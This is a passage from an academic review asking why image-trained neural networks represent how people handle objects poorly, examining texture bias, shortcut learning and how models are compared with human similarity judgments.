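If a readout from a network does badly on new objects while people, or a readout from another network, do well with the same pictures, that is evidence that the network fails to extract visible information. Oneata and colleagues' results fit this pattern for object attributes in general. One network design scored 29.0 when trained on ImageNet's 1,000 labels and 43.3 when trained on a larger set with many more labels. Both versions were tested on the same pictures, so the one trained on ImageNet must have extracted less information, or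 at least made less of it available to a linear readout. A linear readout may miss a property that depends on a combination of features no weighted sum can capture. Oneata and colleagues had too few examples to fit more complex readouts, and 80 objects would also be too few.

Two results are needed to show that a network extracts information about handling but gives it too little weight. First, a readout would have to predict handling for new objects that resemble each other in shape and size. Second, increasing the weight of the features that the readout uses would have to make the network's choices more like people's on triplets that depend on handling, again with new objects. Nobody has reported both for a CNN trained on labelled photographs. Walbrin and colleagues' results from three ImageNet-trained networks are consistent with underweighting, but their readouts may have relied on object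 identity or on visible properties that correlate with grip.

Networks may also miss different aspects of handling for different reasons. Size and elongation help a network learn to label objects, so it could easily contain enough information to predict grip. Whether something acts on other objects is harder to see from its outline. When Cortinovis and colleagues matched tools with other objects for shape, the network's tool units responded about as strongly to the other objects. This suggests that the network fails to extract the difference, though a readout trained on some shape-matched objects and tested on others could still detect it.

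### Fitted and unfitted comparisons

Researchers disagree about whether to fit weights before comparing a network with people. Walbrin and colleagues prefer a fitted comparison because standard RSA weights all features equally and doesn't show which dimensions two systems share. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* gives two more reasons for fitting: a network that works much as people do is still unlikely to weight features as they do, and people differ from one another. The argument against fitting is that a close match without it is unlikely to be a coincidence, while a fitted match may result largely from the fitting.

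That study measured how serious the problem is by creating data for which the right answer was known. The researchers fitted 20 networks to the human THINGS choices, then used one of the fitted networks to generate artificial choices with as much disagreement as there is between people. They then fitted all 20 networks to these choices from scratch and checked whether the source network predicted new artificial choices best. They repeated this with every network as the source.

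With a few thousand triplets for fitting, the network that generated the artificial choices predicted them best less than 20 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 5 per cent. The figure was still below 50 per cent with 100,000 triplets and below 80 per cent with 4.2 million. Testing on pictures left out of the fit did not solve this problem, and neither did giving every network the same number of features. Networks whose similarities had to change most to match people were especially hard to identify, because other networks could predict their artificial choices as well or better.

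The errors also favoured particular networks. A version of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder often scored highest when another network had generated the choices. Walbrin and colleagues used a different version of CLIP and a different task, and their test on new objects is good evidence that CLIP's features predict grip. But CLIP's higher *R*² doesn't show that it represents manipulation in a more human way than the ImageNet-trained networks do. It may just have features that a regression can adapt to many purposes.

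Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, found the same weakness in simulated brain data. They compared the model that had generated the data with a rival that shared most of its features. In one low-noise condition, fitting weights raised the right model's correlation with the data from 0.37 to 0.62 and the rival's from 0.33 to 0.59. With more noise, the right model scored higher than the rival in 72 per cent of simulations with fitting and 75 per cent without it. Fitting therefore improved the scores without making the right model easier to identify.

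Comparing without fitting also has drawbacks. In the THINGS study, less flexible comparisons were better at identifying the right network but worse at predicting people's choices. Gao and colleagues also simulated responses that depended on only ten of 20 features, then increased the correlations among the other ten. The accuracy of one unfitted form of RSA fell from 91.6 to 76.1 per cent, while that of regression stayed at about 94 per cent. Similarly, a large group of features that all follow elongation or animacy could hide a real match on handling.

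A readout that works on new objects shows that a network's features carry usable information about handling, but a small difference between two networks' readouts is weak evidence of which network is more like people. A null result from unfitted RSA, such as the one for action, does not show whether the features carry that information.

Pictures chosen to make the competing models disagree would help more than additional data of the same kind. In simulations for *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), such pictures identified the true model more often than randomly chosen ones, for all three families of pictures. For handling, a rolling pin, a pencil and a tennis ball form such a triplet, because judging by shape and judging by grip lead to different choices. People's choices on many such triplets could be compared first with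 a network's choices without any fitting, and then with those of a readout fitted to other objects.

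## The explanation from texture and shape

Image-trained networks may extract too little about handling because they have a texture bias, a tendency to classify an object by its surface pattern when the pattern and the shape disagree. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Networks recognise objects mainly by their texture.
2. People recognise and compare objects mainly by their shape.
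3. An object's shape shows how a person can hold and move it.
4. Networks therefore miss similarities in handling.

Recent experiments cast doubt on the claim that these networks rely more on texture than on shape. The evidence that people rely on shape is stronger for naming objects than for comparing them. Shape also reveals more about how to grip an object than about what to do with it.

### Cue-conflict images

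In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested networks and people on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. They started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten from each of 16 categories such as cat, elephant, bottle and knife. They also used 48 photographs of textures, which showed patches of skin or fur for animals and often showed many copies of the object side by side, such as rows of bottles, for manmade objects.

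A style-transfer program then adjusted a picture until it had the contours of an object in one photograph and the surface patterns of a texture in another. One result was a cat with the skin of an elephant, which ResNet-50 labelled "Indian elephant" with a probability of 64 per cent. The team made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images. People saw each one for 300 milliseconds and chose one of the 16 categories, with no hint about whether to go by shape or texture.

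The usual score for this test is

shape bias = shape choices / (shape choices + texture choices)

Shape bias is the proportion of shape matches among the answers that match either the shape or the texture. If 30 of 100 answers match the shape, 20 match the texture and 50 match neither, the shape bias is 30/50, or 60 per cent.

People's shape bias was 95.9 per cent, and all four CNNs scored below 50 per cent. The table also shows how well three of these designs predicted people's similarity ratings for animals in Peterson and colleagues' 2016 study.

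| | Shape bias | Variance explained in animal ratings |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 32% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 35% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | not tested |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 43% |

VGG-16 matched people best and AlexNet worst, the opposite of what we would expect if texture bias were the main reason why networks' similarities differ from people's. Three networks and one kind of object are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison shows that a network with a strong texture bias can still predict human similarity judgments better than networks with a weaker one.

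The cue-conflict test also measures how people name objects, not how they compare them. Shape is enough for naming. *Learning from infant perspective* describes experiments in which young children identified familiar objects from silhouettes about as well as from realistic images. To study comparison, Mukherjee and Rogers (2024), in *Using drawings and deep neural networks to characterize the building blocks*, showed 85 people line drawings of birds, dogs, chairs and cars, and asked which of two drawings was more like a third. The drawings had almost no texture, yet people's choices depended mostly on the object's category, and the features of five networks added little to the prediction of those choices. The networks' features were more useful for abstract shapes that belonged to no category.

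People may therefore use shape to identify objects, then compare the objects partly by what they know about them. But with only four categories, many comparisons were easy to answer by category, so the experiment probably understates the role of shape within a category.

### Local and global shape

Texture bias seems to be weaker for manmade objects, which include most things people use as tools. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) filled each of 40 silhouettes with the surface of a different object, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball. VGG-19, a 19-layer CNN, gave the shape label a higher probability than the texture label for 14 of the 20 manmade objects, but for only 3 of the 20 animals. It was poor at identifying either, and its first choice matched the shape in only five of the 40 pictures and the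 texture in four.

Baker and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. A sofa can have almost any pattern, so its texture is a poor clue to its label, while a leopard's fur varies little. Manmade objects also tend to have distinctive parts, such as the claw of a hammer, that a network can recognise without representing the whole shape.

To test this last idea, the team altered six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised, including a hammer, a violin and a camel. In one version, they rearranged the parts, which kept most of the local edges but destroyed the overall shape. In the other, they kept the overall shape but made the outline saw-toothed. After a one-second look, people recognised 23 per cent of the rearranged objects and 92 per cent of the saw-toothed ones. By contrast, VGG-19's five most probable labels included the right one for five of the six rearranged objects and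 for none of the saw-toothed ones.

Six silhouettes are a small sample, and the saw teeth may have acted as a texture, since the network often labelled these pictures as curly-haired dogs. The rearranged objects are better evidence. VGG-19 still recognised the rearranged hammer, but none of the ten participants did, even with unlimited time. The rearrangement also made the hammer impossible to swing.

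Two years earlier, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) had reached a more favourable conclusion about networks in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*. They used nine invented shapes that varied in proportions (tall, square or wide) and outline (spiky, smooth or cube-like). People group these shapes by outline, as did the upper layers of three CNNs, whereas a comparison of pixels groups them by proportions.

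In another experiment, Kubilius and colleagues used 54 photographs from six categories, chosen so that each object had a counterpart of similar shape in another category. The networks' similarities correlated at 0.3 to 0.4 with people's judgments of shape, close to the noise ceiling. But much simpler models of image features did about as well, because objects with similar shapes in this set also had similar pixels.

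These findings are compatible with Baker and colleagues' results. A short stretch of outline is enough to tell a spiky shape from a smooth one, so a network could make that distinction without representing how the parts of an object fit together.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, find three faults in the cue-conflict test. First, the "textures" include colours and pieces of outline. For example, a surface covered with small bottles still shows the shape of a bottle. Second, the texture fills the background as well as the object, which gives a network more of it to respond to. Third, people answered by clicking on silhouettes of the 16 categories, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

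Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid of squares and shuffling them. A 3×3 grid leaves fairly large parts intact, while a 6×6 grid breaks up the parts too. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 pictures from 16 categories. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

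| | Texture smoothed | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer CNN) | 93% | 95% | 65% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95% | 96% | 76% |

The score of ResNet-50 with basic training fell far more under the 6×6 shuffle than under smoothing, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. Modern training, which included stronger changes to the training images and a longer schedule, more than doubled the score on the 6×6 shuffle with the same architecture.

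However, the comparison between texture and shape is uneven. By the team's measures, a filter of almost the same strength left about half of the texture in a picture, while the 6×6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Smoothing may therefore have reduced accuracy less simply because the filter removed less. Comparing networks with people avoids this problem, because both saw the same pictures. After smoothing, people lost 2 per cent of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost 20 per cent, so that network depended on texture more than people do.

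The results with shuffled pictures support Baker and colleagues' account. ResNet-50 performed fairly well when large parts changed places but not when the parts themselves were broken up. Its main difference from people may be that it relies on parts but not on their arrangement, which the term "texture bias" doesn't describe very well.

Newer networks still have trouble with whole shapes. The Swiss news report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (Südostschweiz, 2026) describes a study by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues that compared people with more than 200 networks on 240 images from 48 everyday categories. The images included black silhouettes, isolated textures and pictures filled with small copies of an object. Every network did worse than people when only the silhouette identified the object, and none fully reproduced the human pattern across all conditions.

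### Training networks to rely on shape

Texture bias depends on a network's training as well as its design. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped predict the label. Training ResNet-50 on these images raised its shape bias from 22 to 81 per cent.

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) got an even higher score in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* by imitating how children's eyesight develops. Early in training, the pictures are blurred, low in contrast and nearly colourless. They become clearer and more colourful as the network's simulated age rises from birth to 25 years.

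To imitate limited sensitivity to contrast, a program splits each picture into wave-like patterns, from coarse to fine, and deletes those whose power is below a threshold:

*T*ₜ = *P*_max *β* (1 − *C*ₜ) / max(*t*/*λ*, 1)

Here *t* is the simulated age in months, *P*_max is the power of the strongest pattern in the picture and *C*ₜ is people's sensitivity to contrast at that age, from 0 to 1. *β* sets the starting threshold, and *λ* controls how quickly it falls. If *β* is 0.0001 and sensitivity is 0 at birth, the program deletes every pattern with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power. At full sensitivity, it deletes nothing.

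A standard ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million photographs had a shape bias of 34 per cent. The version that Lu and colleagues tuned most strongly for shape reached 90 per cent, about the level of a four-year-old. Another version reached 70 per cent and also labelled photographs slightly more accurately than the standard network (65.0 per cent against 63.0). In a separate comparison, the contrast changes alone raised the shape bias from 34 to 73 per cent, while blur alone raised it only to 41. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* applies a similar sequence to networks that learn without labels from videos of objects.

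It is therefore possible to remove most of the texture bias that the cue-conflict test measures. But a high score on that test doesn't mean that a network represents shape as people do. The score is a ratio, so it rises when a network gets worse at recognising textures, even if it gets no better at recognising shapes. In the earlier example, 30 answers matched the shape and 20 matched the texture. If 15 of those texture matches become answers that match neither, the shape bias rises from 60 to 86 per cent.

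Lu and colleagues found such a case when they tested networks on scenes whose contents form a hidden shape, which people recognise easily. A standard ResNet-50 identified the shape in 8.7 per cent of the pictures, and one trained on restyled photographs did so in only 14.3 per cent, despite its high shape bias. The network with the child-like training reached 36.2 per cent, the best result of any model tested, but it still missed most of the shapes.

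### Same pieces, different objects

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether networks represent the arrangement of parts. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one object in one arrangement and a different object in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. Both pictures contain the same pieces, so a network can't tell them apart by texture or by the parts inside the pieces. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both objects correctly. With nine categories, guessing would succeed on 1 pair in 81.

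ResNet-50 got 17 per cent of the pairs right. Training on restyled photographs greatly increased the tested networks' shape bias but had little or no effect on their accuracy. Some newer networks came close to human accuracy. DINOv2, a transformer that learned from images without labels, got 61 per cent, and a network trained with captions got 78. Image training can therefore produce a good representation of how parts fit together, although the older CNNs in the similarity literature mostly lacked one.

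Doshi and colleagues also measured similarity inside the networks, which is more directly relevant to human similarity judgments. In every layer of ResNet-50, a wolf was more similar to an elephant made from the same pieces than to another wolf made from different pieces. In a high-scoring network trained with captions, the early layers showed the same pattern but the later ones reversed it. ResNet-50 could therefore represent two tools with similar parts as similar even if the parts fit together differently.

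### Parts, relations and geometry

Judgments about unfamiliar objects show what a more human-like representation of shape might contain. In *Can machine learning account for human visual object shape similarity judgments?*, German and Jacobs (2020) used Fribbles, invented objects that look a little like animals. Each Fribble has the same body and one of three possible parts at each of four places, which gives 81 objects. Ninety-nine people judged which of two Fribbles was more similar in three-dimensional shape to a third. The pictures showed the Fribbles from 14 viewpoints, and people were told to ignore the viewpoint.

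German and Jacobs tried to predict these choices from three descriptions of the objects: the pixels, the features of VGG-16, and a list of 12 numbers that records which part is in each place. For each description, they fitted the distance

*d*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = (*x*₁ − *x*₂)ᵀ *A* (*x*₁ − *x*₂)

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the lists for two objects and *A* is a table of weights. Guessing would be right half the time. The list of parts predicted 71 to 72 per cent of all the choices, and 78 to 79 per cent of those from the most attentive participants. The pixels predicted at most about 62 per cent even for that group, and VGG-16's features did only slightly better than the pixels.

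VGG-16's features contained information about the parts. A small network trained on these features recovered the list of parts almost perfectly when its training included every viewpoint, but did much worse on new viewpoints. The features represented how each part looks from a given side more than the part itself.

The list of parts had an advantage because the researchers wrote it, so it doesn't explain how people find the parts in a picture. Xu and colleagues' experiment with coffee mugs also showed that people sometimes consider viewpoint, and a model that ignores viewpoint would fail on the choices where they do.

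In *Human Shape Representations Are Not an Emergent Property of Learning* (2023), Malhotra and colleagues changed objects by controlled amounts. The number of changed relations between parts best predicted people's responses, while CNNs were equally sensitive to every kind of change. Training networks on objects that could be identified only by these relations didn't make the networks more sensitive to relations in general. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that people infer a solid object from the image on the retina and treat a changed relation as a change to that object, which a network trained to label images doesn't need to do.

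In *A failure to learn object shape geometry*, Heinke, Wachman and colleagues (2021) trained six CNNs, including AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, to distinguish drawings of possible objects from drawings of impossible ones, in which every corner looks right but the whole could not exist in three dimensions. None of the CNNs could do this reliably, although people could. The CNNs were very accurate when a local feature was enough to classify the drawings.

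Handling a solid object depends on its geometry because a person has to fit a hand around it. A network that can't distinguish possible solid objects from impossible ones is unlikely to represent well where fingers and a thumb could close on an object. This is an inference, since Heinke and colleagues did not test grasping. The six networks they tested are also all older designs.

For simple outlines, a better measure of shape can improve a model's match with human judgments. *An image-computable model of human visual shape similarity* reports that ShapeComp, a model built to compare shapes, predicted people's similarity judgments of novel shapes better than object-recognition CNNs.

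### What shape reveals about handling

Even a network with a human-like representation of shape would not necessarily represent how people use objects. A drinking straw and a knitting needle are both long, thin and straight, but people drink through one and loop yarn with the other. A better representation of shape would make the two more similar for the network. Real networks showed a similar pattern on Kubilius and colleagues' 54 photographs, where the networks' similarities followed people's shape judgments much more closely than people's category judgments. Networks also barely separated tools from other objects when Cortinovis and colleagues matched the two groups for shape.

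A defender of the texture explanation could reply that outline and elongation are poor measures of shape, and that an object's parts reveal much more. A handle shows where the hand goes, a blade shows which edge cuts, and the angle between them limits how a person can move the tool. Baker and colleagues make the related point that manmade objects have different parts depending on their purpose, but they offer it as a reason why CNNs recognise such objects, not as a finding about grasping. Xu and colleagues found that grip helped to predict the judged similarity of unfamiliar wooden blocks, which gives the reply some support.

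The reply works better for grip than for movement or function. A screwdriver and an awl both have a handle and a thin metal shaft, and people hold them in much the same way, but they twist the screwdriver and push the awl. Only someone who knows about screws could tell this from the small difference at the tip. The reply also requires networks to be sensitive to how an object's parts fit together, and training on restyled photographs hardly improved this.

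Comparing a texture-biased and a shape-biased version of the same network would show how much of the gap texture bias explains. Among a wooden spoon, a metal ladle and a wooden chopping board, shape and handling both pair the spoon with the ladle, while texture pairs it with the board. Among a screwdriver, an awl and a corkscrew, handling pairs the screwdriver with the corkscrew, but shape pairs the screwdriver with the awl. If the explanation is right, the shape-biased network should do better than the texture-biased one on triplets like the first, but no better, and perhaps worse, on triplets like the second. Neither Geirhos and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues report such a comparison, and Lu and colleagues list the "bodily action repertoire" among the aspects of human vision still to be explored.

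## The explanation from shortcut learning

Networks may poorly represent how people handle objects because they can label photographs well enough without that information. This explanation draws on research into shortcuts, which are cues that lead to the right label in training but fail elsewhere. A texture, a background, a watermark or a single pixel can be a shortcut.

### What counts as a shortcut

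In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a network as using a shortcut when it does well on the pictures it was trained on and on new pictures of the same kind, but fails on pictures that differ systematically from the training set.

In their example, a small network learned to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network labelled new pictures correctly as long as they followed this pattern, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to use location instead of shape. Counting white pixels would have worked too, because the moons were smaller.

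Suppose every hammer in a training set lies on a workbench and every screwdriver in a drawer. The table shows how three ways of recognising the hammers would perform.

| What the network uses | Training photographs | New photographs, same settings | Hammers in drawers |
|---|---|---|---|
| memory of individual photographs | succeeds | fails | fails |
| the workbench | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
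| the shape of the hammer | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

A network that relies on the workbench has learned a shortcut. An ordinary test on new photographs would not detect this, although it detects overfitting, such as memorising individual photographs.

Texture bias is narrower than shortcut learning because it concerns only one cue and describes what a network does when texture and shape disagree. Burgert and colleagues point out that in such a conflict, a network may follow a cue because it is more salient, not because it is more predictive. A shortcut also differs from a lack of information, where the photograph contains no better cue.

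### Why training stops rewarding new features

The cross-entropy loss gives a network less and less reason to learn new features as its answers improve. With only two labels, "hammer" and "screwdriver", the probability *p* of the right label depends on the margin *m*, which is the right label's score minus the wrong label's:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*m*))

The loss is −ln *p*, which falls at a rate of 1 − *p* as the margin grows. The gradient is therefore large when the network is unsure and almost zero when it is confident.

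Suppose the network first learns to tell a hammer's broad head from a screwdriver's thin shaft. It could then learn a visible clue to how each tool is moved, such as whether most of the weight is far from the hand, which suits swinging, or in line with the handle, which suits twisting. The table uses invented probabilities to show how much this clue would lower the loss if it added 1 to the margin.

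| Photograph | When the network would learn the clue | *p* before the clue | 1 − *p* | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hammer | before learning about heads | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| screwdriver | before learning about heads | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| hammer | after learning about heads | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| screwdriver | after learning about heads | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.013 |

The same clue lowers the loss over the two photographs about 33 times as much if the network learns it first. Once the heads are enough to separate the tools, representing that people swing one and twist the other barely lowers the loss further. But the gradient stays large for photographs the network still mislabels, so a clue to how people handle an object would still be useful if it separated labels the network confuses.

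*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a version of this result for a simplified network with two labels and two features. Let *s*₁ be the strength of the stronger feature in the training data and *z*₂ the trained network's response to the weaker one. If the network's learning of the two features is linked, then

d*z*₂ / d(*s*₁²) < 0

Strengthening the strong feature therefore makes the network less responsive to the weak one, even though the weak one also predicts the label. The paper compares this to learning from a chess book that marks every best move with a red arrow. A network that learns to follow the arrows makes no more errors to learn from, so it never learns chess.

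In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) also argue that the cross-entropy loss leads networks to ignore useful content. For almost any ImageNet picture, they could change the content that defines its category without changing the network's hidden activations.

Features that a network doesn't need may still survive in a weaker form. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. When only one property determined the label, readouts from the trained networks could identify the other two more often than chance, but less accurately than readouts from an untrained network. When two properties predicted the label equally well, the networks represented one of them much more clearly. Colour was represented more clearly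 than shape, and shape more clearly than texture, which matches the order of how accurately readouts could identify these properties before training.

A network trained to label objects could therefore retain some information about handling even if the labels never required it. The preference for shape over texture also shows that the pictures affect which feature is easy to learn, so texture may not always displace features related to handling.

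### Planting a cue in the training pictures

Researchers can test for shortcuts by adding a cue to the training pictures and then removing or reversing it. Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, changed one of the 50,176 pixels in each picture, using ten categories that included aeroplanes and horses. The pixel's position and colour varied a little within each category but differed between categories. VGG-16 and ResNet-101 labelled new pictures almost perfectly when the pixel was present. Without it, their accuracy fell to near chance, although ResNet-101 did somewhat better than VGG-16. When a picture carried another category's pixel, accuracy was at or below chance. Both networks had already learned to label ImageNet photographs, so earlier training on real objects did not prevent the shortcut.

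*Gradient Starvation* reports a test in which a network had to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The digits' colour matched the label in 80 to 90 per cent of the training pictures but only 10 per cent of the test pictures. The network scored 91.1 per cent in training and 23.7 per cent in the test. A second network, trained on grey digits, scored 73.0 per cent in the test. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the most it could score was 75 per cent. The shapes were therefore learnable, but the first network relied on colour instead.

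The researchers largely fixed this problem by adding a penalty of (λ/2)*ŷ*² to the loss for each picture, where *ŷ* is the network's score and λ sets the size of the penalty. This discourages very large scores, so the network can't become extremely confident from colour alone. Test accuracy rose to 68.4 per cent, and the network learned the shapes as well as the colours. But the researchers used the test pictures to choose the settings, so the figure may be too optimistic for cases where nobody knows the shortcut in advance.

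A network might also ignore a feature because it cannot learn it. To separate the two explanations, Jarvers and Neumann (2024), in *Teaching deep networks to see shape*, used simple objects such as coloured rectangles. Horizontal rectangles were red or blue, and vertical ones were green or magenta, so a network could label them by either colour or shape. VGG-19, ResNet-50 and two transformers labelled the training pictures almost perfectly. They scored about 50 per cent, or chance, when only shape was available, and near 0 per cent when the colours were swapped between the shapes.

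Jarvers and Neumann then trained networks on grey objects that differed only in shape. Their small convolutional networks reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy, although most had largely ignored shape when colour was available. This is good evidence that those networks had used colour as a shortcut. Some of the other designs could not learn the task even from the grey objects, which suggests that their architecture limited them instead.

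An equivalent test for handling would use tools that differ in how people move them but not in any simpler visible way. If a CNN could learn to separate these tools from visual clues to their handling, but did not use those clues when colour or outline also predicted the label, shortcut learning would be a good explanation. If it couldn't learn to separate them, the clues might be missing from the pictures or the network might be unable to extract them.

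### People given the same cues

People also ignore some useful cues, but not the same ones as networks. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) taught people and ResNet-50 to sort figures made of coloured patches into five categories. The figure's overall shape predicted its category in 80 per cent of the training pictures, while a second cue predicted it in all of them.

When the second cue was the position of one patch, the colour of one segment or the average size of the patches, people continued to rely on shape. On test pictures with only the second cue, their accuracy was between 18 and 24 per cent, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing. ResNet-50 relied almost entirely on the second cue. It still favoured that cue after training on restyled photographs to increase its shape bias, even when the researchers allowed only its last layer to change. But when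 the second cue was the colour of the whole figure, 18 of 25 people relied on it.

In a later experiment, the team removed the useful shapes, told people which cue to look for and gave them more time. People still couldn't learn to use the position of a patch or the colour of a segment, so a failure to notice these cues doesn't fully explain why they hadn't used them. What people learn from a labelling task therefore depends on abilities and habits they bring to it.

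### Larger and newer models

Newer training methods and larger datasets have not removed shortcuts. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) planted a cue that people can hardly see. They assigned each ImageNet label one of 22 JPEG compression settings and varied how many of the label's photographs were saved with it. As the link between label and setting became stronger, readouts from ResNet-50 identified the settings more accurately, and the settings interfered more with recognising objects. When the link was strong, the network also became less accurate on ordinary photographs.

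The original ImageNet photographs already contain a weak link of this kind, and it is slightly stronger in a larger version of ImageNet. Networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to compression, though their training also differed in other small ways. The team found that camera settings had a similar effect on networks trained with captions.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models trained on images and text. In one test, the models had to identify the type of car in pictures where both the background and a nearby object could be misleading, such as a pickup truck on a city street beside a traffic light. The score was each model's accuracy on its worst combination of car, background and object.

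A model's size correlated at 0.68 with its accuracy on ImageNet but at only 0.05 with its score on the cars. When only size changed, larger models scored on average 2.6 percentage points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on the cars, although the car results varied widely. The amount of training data correlated more strongly with the car score, at 0.41. Models trained on one carefully filtered dataset averaged 78.7 per cent on the cars, compared with 54.1 per cent for an unfiltered dataset of similar size. These averages mix different model designs, so filtering may not explain the whole gap.

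Large models that answer questions about pictures have the same weakness. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found that even the best of 15 such models often relied on misleading associations. Further training on artificial examples helped models handle new misleading associations but lowered their overall performance.

None of these experiments tested handling. They show that size and captions don't guarantee that a model will use the intended feature, but they don't show that shortcuts cause the gap in action similarity.

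### Learning which objects go together

A network can also learn useful associations that its labels don't require. In *Contextual associations represented both in neural networks and human behavior*, Aminoff, Baror and colleagues (2022) gave an ImageNet-trained VGG-16 photographs of 73 pairs of related objects, such as a bicycle and a helmet or an easel and a palette. Each object appeared alone on a white background, so the network couldn't link paired objects through their surroundings.

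For each pair, the team divided the average similarity between the related objects by their average similarity to unrelated objects. A ratio above 1 means the network represents the related objects as more alike than unrelated ones. After the team removed two pairs with extreme values, the average ratio in the last hidden layer was 2.01, compared with 3.05 for different photographs of the same kind of object. Related pairs were not significantly more alike in their pixels or edge directions, but these crude measures could miss a shared material or similar parts.

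The network's ratios correlated at about 0.80 with people's judgments of how related the objects were, mostly because of the large difference between related and unrelated pairs. Among related pairs alone, the correlation was only 0.20 to 0.23 and was significant in just one of three experiments. The network therefore learned which objects go together much better than how strongly people associate them.

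People's brains also represent such associations. Bonner and Epstein (2021), in *Object representations in the human brain reflect the co-occurrence statistics of vision*, calculated which objects tend to appear together in 22,210 labelled scenes. These patterns predicted brain activity when people looked at single objects without their usual surroundings, most accurately in an area that responds to scenes. Bonner and Epstein did not test an image classifier but suggest that a CNN might learn the same patterns.

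Learning from co-occurrence could give a network some information about how objects are used, since people often photograph things while using them. But people may handle objects differently even when they use them together, as when they wear a helmet and pedal a bicycle. A hammer and a screwdriver often share a toolbox, so co-occurrence could lead a network to represent them as more similar, even though people swing one and twist the other. A tennis racket and a carpet beater require similar swings but rarely appear in the same photograph.

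Photographs of hands holding tools are a more promising source because they show the grip. But whatever Cortinovis and colleagues' networks learned from such photographs, it did not lead them to represent hands as more similar to tools than to other manipulable objects.

### A shortcut or a different task

Under Geirhos and colleagues' definition, ignoring how objects are handled is a shortcut only if a network mislabels some pictures by relying on appearance that it would label correctly by using handling. Such pictures are probably rare, because a hammer still looks like a hammer on a beach, in a drawing or painted pink. An exception might be a hammer so unusually designed that people can name it only by working out how to use it.

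Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". A researcher who wants a network to see objects as people do could therefore call it a shortcut when the network ignores how objects are handled. But the training labels did not reflect that aim. By the researcher's reasoning, a network would also be taking a shortcut if it ignored what objects cost or how they smell.

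A network can miss information because of a fault in learning or because of a mismatch between the task it was trained on and the task it is tested on. The experiment with coloured digits showed a fault in learning. Shape helped to predict the labels but the network failed to use it, and a change to the loss largely corrected this without changing the labels. In a mismatch, the missing information doesn't help to predict the labels, so learning the same labels better may not help.

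Much of the action gap seems to come from a mismatch between the training loss and the way people judge similarity. People who compare movements would group a hammer with a hatchet because they swing both, but the cross-entropy loss doesn't reward that grouping. A feature that represents swinging can help a network separate hammers from screwdrivers, but not hammers from hatchets.

The term "shortcut" better describes ResNet-50's weak sensitivity to how an object's parts fit together. Greater sensitivity would help the network label silhouettes and other unusual pictures, and might also improve its representation of grip.

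If a mismatch explains the rest of the gap, training on actions should narrow it. But Cortinovis and colleagues' video-trained network did not represent hands as more similar to tools. This result counts against the simplest version of the mismatch explanation, but networks can also learn shortcuts for predicting action labels. For example, a network could learn to label a video "cooking" by recognising a stove, without representing how anyone moves a knife or a spoon.

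## Changing the architecture, the labels or the language

If much of the gap comes from the training task, a different task should narrow it. Researchers have tried new architectures, broader labels, captions and direct training on people's similarity judgments. All of these networks still learn only from pictures, sometimes paired with words, without handling objects. Broader labels and training on people's judgments clearly improve the match with overall similarity judgments. None of the studies in this section tested whether the networks got better at judging how similarly objects are handled.

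### Sixteen designs, almost the same score

The 2022 comparison by Muttenthaler and colleagues includes 16 networks that share their training data, loss and settings but differ in design. Their ImageNet accuracy ranged from 71.7 to 80.8 per cent. With a fitted readout, their odd-one-out accuracy on new THINGS objects ranged only from 55.0 to 56.1 per cent.

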